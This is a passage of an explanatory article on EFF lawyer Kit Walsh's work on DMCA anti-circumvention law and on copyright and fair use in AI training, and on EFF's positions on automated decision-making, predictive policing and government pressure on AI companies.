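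On the licensing claim, Pillard compared Section 1201 to a law against trespass, which sometimes stops a protest but applies equally to people who are not protesting. The Supreme Court had allowed a facial challenge to a city's permits for newspaper racks because every rack distributes speech. Pillard's court found no such regular connection between breaking a digital lock and speech, so it did not decide whether the rulemaking has the safeguards a censor would need.

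Her point about repair is the strongest in the opinion. An overbreadth claim depends on the proportion of unconstitutional applications to constitutional ones, and a law that covers tractors, insulin pumps and pirated films has many applications that raise no free-speech problem. She was less convincing when she suggested that if the First Amendment did protect lock-breaking for fair use, Section 1201 would hardly deter anyone, since a film-maker could break the lock and raise the Constitution as a defence. Raising that defence means first risking a lawsuit or prosecution, and Green and Huang had sued because they were unwilling to take that risk.

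### What a future plaintiff could still bring

Pillard left several kinds of challenge open. A speaker could still show that the ban burdens her own work so heavily that it fails intermediate scrutiny. She would need evidence, which Huang lacked, of a specific lawful use, that the alternatives are inadequate, and that allowing that use would not expose other works to piracy. A narrow research or film project would suit such a challenge better than a device for sale to the public.

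Someone could also challenge a particular exemption for favouring certain content or viewpoints, and strict scrutiny might then apply. One possible basis was the different treatment of documentary and fictional films, which the plaintiffs mentioned but did not develop into an argument. The Librarian has since narrowed that difference by letting makers of fictional films break digital locks to use short clips for parody, or for the clips' biographical or historical significance.

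A third possibility is to read Section 1201 more narrowly, which would avoid the constitutional question. In 2004 the Federal Circuit held in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* that the section forbids breaking a lock only when doing so is reasonably related to copyright infringement. Under that reading, a person making fair use would not violate the section. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, disagreed in 2010. Green and Huang had asked Sullivan for a similar interpretation in the district court, and he refused because it would undo the scheme Congress wrote. They did not ask the D.C. Circuit to adopt *Chamberlain*, so Pillard expressed no opinion on it.

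Earlier in 2024, the D.C. Circuit held in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* that the Administrative Procedure Act applies to the exemption rulemaking, contrary to Sullivan's 2019 ruling. Applicants whom the Librarian turns down can therefore ask a judge to set aside an arbitrary refusal, a remedy that Green and Huang did not have. This partly answers EFF's complaint that nobody could review the Librarian's decisions, although a lawsuit may take up much of an exemption's three-year term.

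In the 2024 ruling, Pillard cited an exemption that lets certain researchers break the locks on e-books to analyse large collections of text by computer, but only for scholarly research and teaching. Under the ruling, anyone copying locked works in bulk for another purpose cannot count on a general First Amendment right to break the locks, even if copyright law would treat the copying itself as fair use.

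## The move into AI law

When the D.C. Circuit ruled against Green and Huang in August 2024, Walsh had been working on AI for more than a year. She published *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art*, an analysis of image generators, on EFF's website on 3 April 2023. On 30 October 2023 she submitted *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* to the Copyright Office as EFF's Director of AI and Access-to-Knowledge Legal Projects, the earliest dated use found of that job title. She apparently kept her old rank, because EFF introduced her on its podcast in 2024 as a senior staff attorney "serving as Director". These documents do not give a reason for her change of role.

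### How an image generator uses its training images

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other material after training on large collections of existing works. Stable Diffusion, the system Walsh wrote about, turns a written prompt into a picture. By early 2023 its makers faced a class action from artists and a suit from Getty Images, the stock photo company. Walsh divided the copyright question into three steps: collecting the images, storing information about them, and producing new images.

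Collecting means downloading copies from the web, as search engines do to index pages. Walsh thought this was very likely fair use, because a right to do something lawful means little if the steps leading up to it are illegal. EFF had made a similar argument about car software in 2015. But the argument works only if the finished system mostly makes lawful images, so the later steps matter more.

In the second step, the system records how arrangements of pixels go with words in the captions. The model's makers trained it on more than five billion images, but it takes up only about four gigabytes, which is less than one byte per image. Even a tiny image file takes up thousands of bytes, so the model cannot hold copies of all its training images. Walsh called the artists' description of it as a compressed archive "just wrong".

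An average can't rule out copies of particular images, though. If the model held a thousand pictures at 100 kilobytes each, they would take up 100 megabytes, a fortieth of the model, and the average for the other images would fall only from 0.8 bytes to 0.78. Walsh knew this, and she didn't address whether the model stored any of its training images until the third step.

The artists also claimed that the model itself was a derivative work of every image in the collection, meaning a new work based on an earlier one, which the copyright owner has the right to control. Walsh gave three reasons to doubt it:

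- A derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the original, and a ten-line summary of a 15,000-line epic is not.
- Much of what the model records belongs to nobody, such as the fact that cats have four legs or the habit of drawing wavy lines to show shaking.
- Whatever protected expression it takes from any one image may be too little to count.

If a court disagreed, Walsh still expected fair use to protect the model. She worried more about how the artists' theory would affect other artists. If borrowing any element made a work derivative, someone who drew eyes like a favourite illustrator's could be sued.

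Getty's suit concerned the third step, the images the generator produced. Its only example was a distorted Getty watermark in some of them. EFF explained in a companion post that the generator had learned to associate the watermark with red-carpet photographs. That suggests Getty's pictures were in the training data, but not that the generator had reproduced one of them.

Walsh conceded that a generator can produce something close to a training image that appeared many times during training. Citing privacy research, she put the chance of duplicating an image, even with a prompt designed to do it, at "literally less than one in a million". She concluded that at most a handful of rightsholders might have a claim.

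The figure does not support that conclusion. One millionth of five billion images is 5,000, so a rate just under one in a million could still mean thousands of reproduced pictures. A picture that appears only once in the collection is unlikely to be reproduced, but famous pictures are at greater risk because people repost them constantly. Walsh did say that removing duplicates would reduce the problem, and that the strongest lawsuit would come from someone whose image a generator had reproduced.

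### Consent, liability and style

In October 2023, she applied this analysis to policy in comments answering a list of questions from the Copyright Office. The office asked whether training should require copyright owners' consent, or at least allow them to refuse. "There is no opting out of fair use", she replied, because fair use by definition needs no permission. She also thought it impractical to ask everyone, since copyright attaches automatically to almost anything original that people write or photograph, including amateur work that nobody is selling.

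Walsh also thought a permission requirement would favour companies that already own large collections or can afford to license them. EFF's companion post had described how firms like Getty could rewrite their standard contracts to make artists hand over training rights, then replace the artists with the resulting models. According to EFF, game companies were already making voice actors waive such rights at the start of recording sessions. This is a serious objection to relying on a new property right, although it assumes that artists negotiate alone. A union might be able to keep such terms out of the contracts.

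Walsh thought whoever does the copying should be liable. In her view, that included a user who steers a generator into reproducing a particular work, even if the work was never in the training data, but not a user who gets an infringing picture by accident and has no way of knowing. She thought developers should rarely be liable for what users do, citing the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in favour of Sony, whose video recorder had many lawful uses.

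This leaves open who would be liable when a model reproduces a memorised picture for an innocent user. Walsh wrote that existing law could handle memorisation, but she didn't say who the defendant would be. Her April analysis implies that it would be the generator's maker, since she described that situation as the best case against such a maker.

Walsh opposed any protection for an artist's style. Copyright already lets owners block works substantially similar to theirs, including many sequels, and she thought a right over something as vague as style would suppress too much original work. She was open to a federal law on the use of people's names and likenesses, but only a narrow one that replaced broader state laws. She wrote that labels on AI-generated material might be useful, as long as they did not become a way to track anonymous speakers or a burden that only large companies could bear.

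### Market harm and pirated books in court

The office also asked how to measure market harm in the fair use test. Walsh answered in one sentence that the statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work" itself. On that reading, a novelist can claim market harm if a chatbot gives readers her book, but not if it helps other people write thousands of competing novels that copy nothing from hers.

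Under the rival theory, known as market dilution, the competing novels count as harm because the developer used the novelist's book to build the system that produces them. The Copyright Office largely accepted this theory in its May 2025 report on AI training, which concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. But the office agreed with EFF that Congress should not impose a licensing scheme for now.

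Two federal judges in San Francisco split on the point the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training a language model on books "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it serves a very different purpose from the originals, and he rejected the dilution theory. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training transformative. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of dilution, but he expected that harm to defeat fair use in many other cases. Both rulings support Walsh's view of the purpose of training, but only Alsup's supports her view of the market.

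EFF addressed the market question in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics. In the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), Corynne McSherry, Mitch Stoltz and Victoria Noble argued that dilution is not a harm copyright law recognises. They noted that film studios had predicted the video recorder would ruin them, but it led to a rental market. The comparison is limited because a language model can write lyrics that compete with the originals, whereas a video recorder cannot make films. Lyrics are also the kind of material Walsh's exception for duplicates would cover, because the same words appear on many websites.

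Another dispute is over where the training copies came from, which Walsh's 2023 analysis barely touched. She had considered images collected from the open web, while the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* complained of books downloaded from pirate sites. Alsup held that Anthropic could not rely on fair use to keep a permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. EFF praised his ruling on training in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) but said it disagreed with other parts of the decision.

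EFF argues that a pirated source should not settle whether AI training is legal, and it told the court in *Kadrey* that the answer should not depend on whether Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to get the books. McSherry and Noble returned to the point in August 2026 in *In re Mosaic*, in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). Chamber of Progress is a technology industry coalition, and many of its partners make or use generative AI. The brief stressed that Alsup had expressed doubts about training on pirated copies but had declined to rule on that basis. It also quoted Chhabria's remark that calling a download piracy "begs the question" of whether it was fair. Judge Charles Breyer had scheduled a hearing for 30 October 2026.

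EFF has also argued for limits on copyright that do not depend on fair use. Programmers suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI relied on Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans removing information such as an author's name from a work. McSherry and Noble responded in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025) that the ban should apply only when someone distributes an otherwise identical copy. Without that limit, they wrote, a reviewer who quotes part of a book could face a claim for leaving out the copyright notice. They cite the 2017 post on licences that Walsh wrote with McSherry.

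Ross Intelligence built a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw, using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a judge's opinion. Ross lost in the trial court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, and the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) asked the appeals court to reverse. Noble, the only lawyer named on EFF's brief, compared a typical headnote with the opinion it came from and found that Thomson Reuters had changed four words of little importance. EFF argued that nobody can own the law. A ruling for Ross on that ground would not settle much about novels or songs.

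Walsh is not among the lawyers named on the *GitHub*, *Ross*, *Concord* or *Mosaic* briefs. She could still have contributed to them, because courts require only the names of the lawyers responsible for a brief. Several of the arguments match the ones she submitted in 2023, but EFF and McSherry had been making them about older technologies for years.

### Low-quality output and artists' livelihoods

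In 2023, Walsh told the Copyright Office there was reason to believe that current generative AI systems were "limited by their very nature to a relatively low quality of output", a claim that has held up badly. She argued that a system trained to imitate common patterns will rehash a genre's familiar themes and break new ground only by accident or in the hands of a creative person. She repeated a version of this argument on the podcast in 2024, telling anyone who thought a generator could replace a commissioned artist, "try it. It's not going to be what you want". She expected generators to compete with stock photography and other less creative work, but thought the higher end of the market was safe.

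EFF's own briefs from 2026 contain evidence against her view. In *Concord*, its lawyers described AI-assisted art on display at San Francisco's airport and a documentary by an MIT architecture professor about Yugoslav war memorials. Those examples fit the exception she allowed, since a person with ideas was using the tool. The *Mosaic* brief is harder to reconcile with her view because it cites a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, of a lung-disease drug that researchers discovered with generative AI. A new molecule good enough to test in patients is more than a rehash of the training data. By 2026 it was no longer reasonable to argue that a system's work must be mediocre because it learns from patterns.

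This weakens her reassurance to artists more than it weakens her legal argument, because copying can be fair use however good the resulting system is. But better output competes with more human work, so the market harm that Walsh would exclude from the fair use test is also larger than she expected in 2023.

On the podcast, Walsh said that artists were right to worry about their income, and that it was "really understandable" for them to turn to copyright, which can bring large damages. She thought the deeper problem was that the gains from automation go to the people who own the machines, while the people who used to do the work have to find another way to live. But she thought a copyright remedy would cause harm elsewhere, since companies had already used copyright against libraries, journalists and online platforms.

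Her preferred remedy was for artists to bargain collectively, although she admitted this was "really not a good enough tool at this point". In her ideal world, which she called "Kitopia", automation would raise everyone's standard of living and people could make art because their basic needs were met. She named no programme for achieving this, and the Copyright Office comments mention only "broader and more flexible tools than copyright law".

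EFF's companion post of 2023 was more concrete, praising a Writers Guild of America West proposal that AI-generated material could not count as a writer's work or as source material for an adaptation. The Guild also believed such material had no copyright, so a studio that wanted to own its script would have to pay a human writer. This gives studios a financial reason to hire people without giving anyone control over AI training.

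Walsh also hoped for AI trained on data that people had agreed to share. She raised this in connection with privacy, so it does not contradict her answer to the Copyright Office on consent, which concerned copyright. A patient may have good reason to object to a company using their medical photograph even if copyright law doesn't let them stop it. Walsh did not explain how a developer should treat a picture that raises both privacy and copyright issues.

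### Automated decisions about people

Walsh said on the podcast that automated decision-making was one of EFF's top priorities in AI. She used the term for any program, however simple, that helps decide what happens to someone. One of her examples was an Excel spreadsheet that a state used to decide who got health care. The spreadsheet left out important factors, and the lawyers who challenged it lost some of their clients before the case was over.

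Her main example was predictive policing, in which police use software to decide where to look for crime or whom to investigate. Doing this well would require data on where crimes happen, but police departments have records of whom they stopped and arrested, which leave out people who were never caught. If officers have concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, the software will send them back there, and the result will look impartial because it came from a computer. Walsh joked that a tool that really predicted crime would send the police to Wall Street. She made the same criticism of software used in parole and pretrial release decisions.

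Public agencies also use such tools to allocate benefits, and companies use them to choose tenants, employees and borrowers. Labour lawyers had told EFF that discrimination was becoming harder to prove because employers could point to an algorithm whose workings no outsider had seen.

The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Walsh expected little from it because some people will use the recommendation as cover for a biased decision they already wanted to make, and others will come to trust the machine and stop checking. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, an EFF technologist on the same episode, added that the reviewer can end up taking the blame for a system that somebody else chose to install.

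Walsh also made the less familiar argument that an agency can set policy by buying software. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule change and let people comment, but it may buy software that applies a rule through procurement, which Walsh called "the process you use to buy a printer". The software can contain policy choices that nobody debated, such as how much weight to give a missed appointment. If the legislature later changes the law and nobody updates the program, the agency keeps applying the old law. Walsh wanted the public to be able to see and challenge these choices before an agency starts using the software.

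Walsh went too far when she said that all AI can do with such records is reinforce the way the system has treated people. A model trained on past decisions can also help find the unfair ones. According to EFF's staff page, her colleague Adam Schwartz obtained prison data on parolees' race, which EFF's clients used to build an AI tool for identifying improper parole denials. Those records were as biased as the ones Walsh described, but the clients used them to look for mistakes rather than to decide who should stay in prison.

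### AI and free speech since 2025

In 2025, the Trump administration moved to keep what it called "woke AI" out of government purchasing. Walsh said in a statement to Mashable that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information through AI. She said it also typically protects the choices of the many people who shape what an AI system writes, so the government cannot dictate which ideas the system conveys. She accepted that officials have more freedom when choosing services for their own use, but said they cannot punish a company for offering the public ideas they dislike.

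This is compatible with her argument about procurement. An agency can refuse software that wrongly denies people benefits, because the agency is responsible for those decisions, but refusing to deal with a company because its public chatbot expresses opinions the agency considers wrong penalizes speech. The hard cases will be when an agency cites accuracy and the company suspects a political motive.

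In its own criticism of the policy, EFF said the administration was all but requiring agencies to use biased models while greatly expanding their use of AI. The version Techdirt republished, *President Trump’s War On “Woke AI” Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare*, includes EFF's objection to machine learning in predictive policing and "other punitive judgments".

In 2026, a court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of government retaliation. EFF joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), the Cato Institute and two other groups in a brief supporting the company. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and argued that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were unconstitutional.

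Other colleagues wrote EFF's later statements on AI that year. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the order as a chance for the state to lead a discussion of AI's risks. After a series of reports about AI breaching websites, *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) pointed AI companies to security practices that long predate AI.
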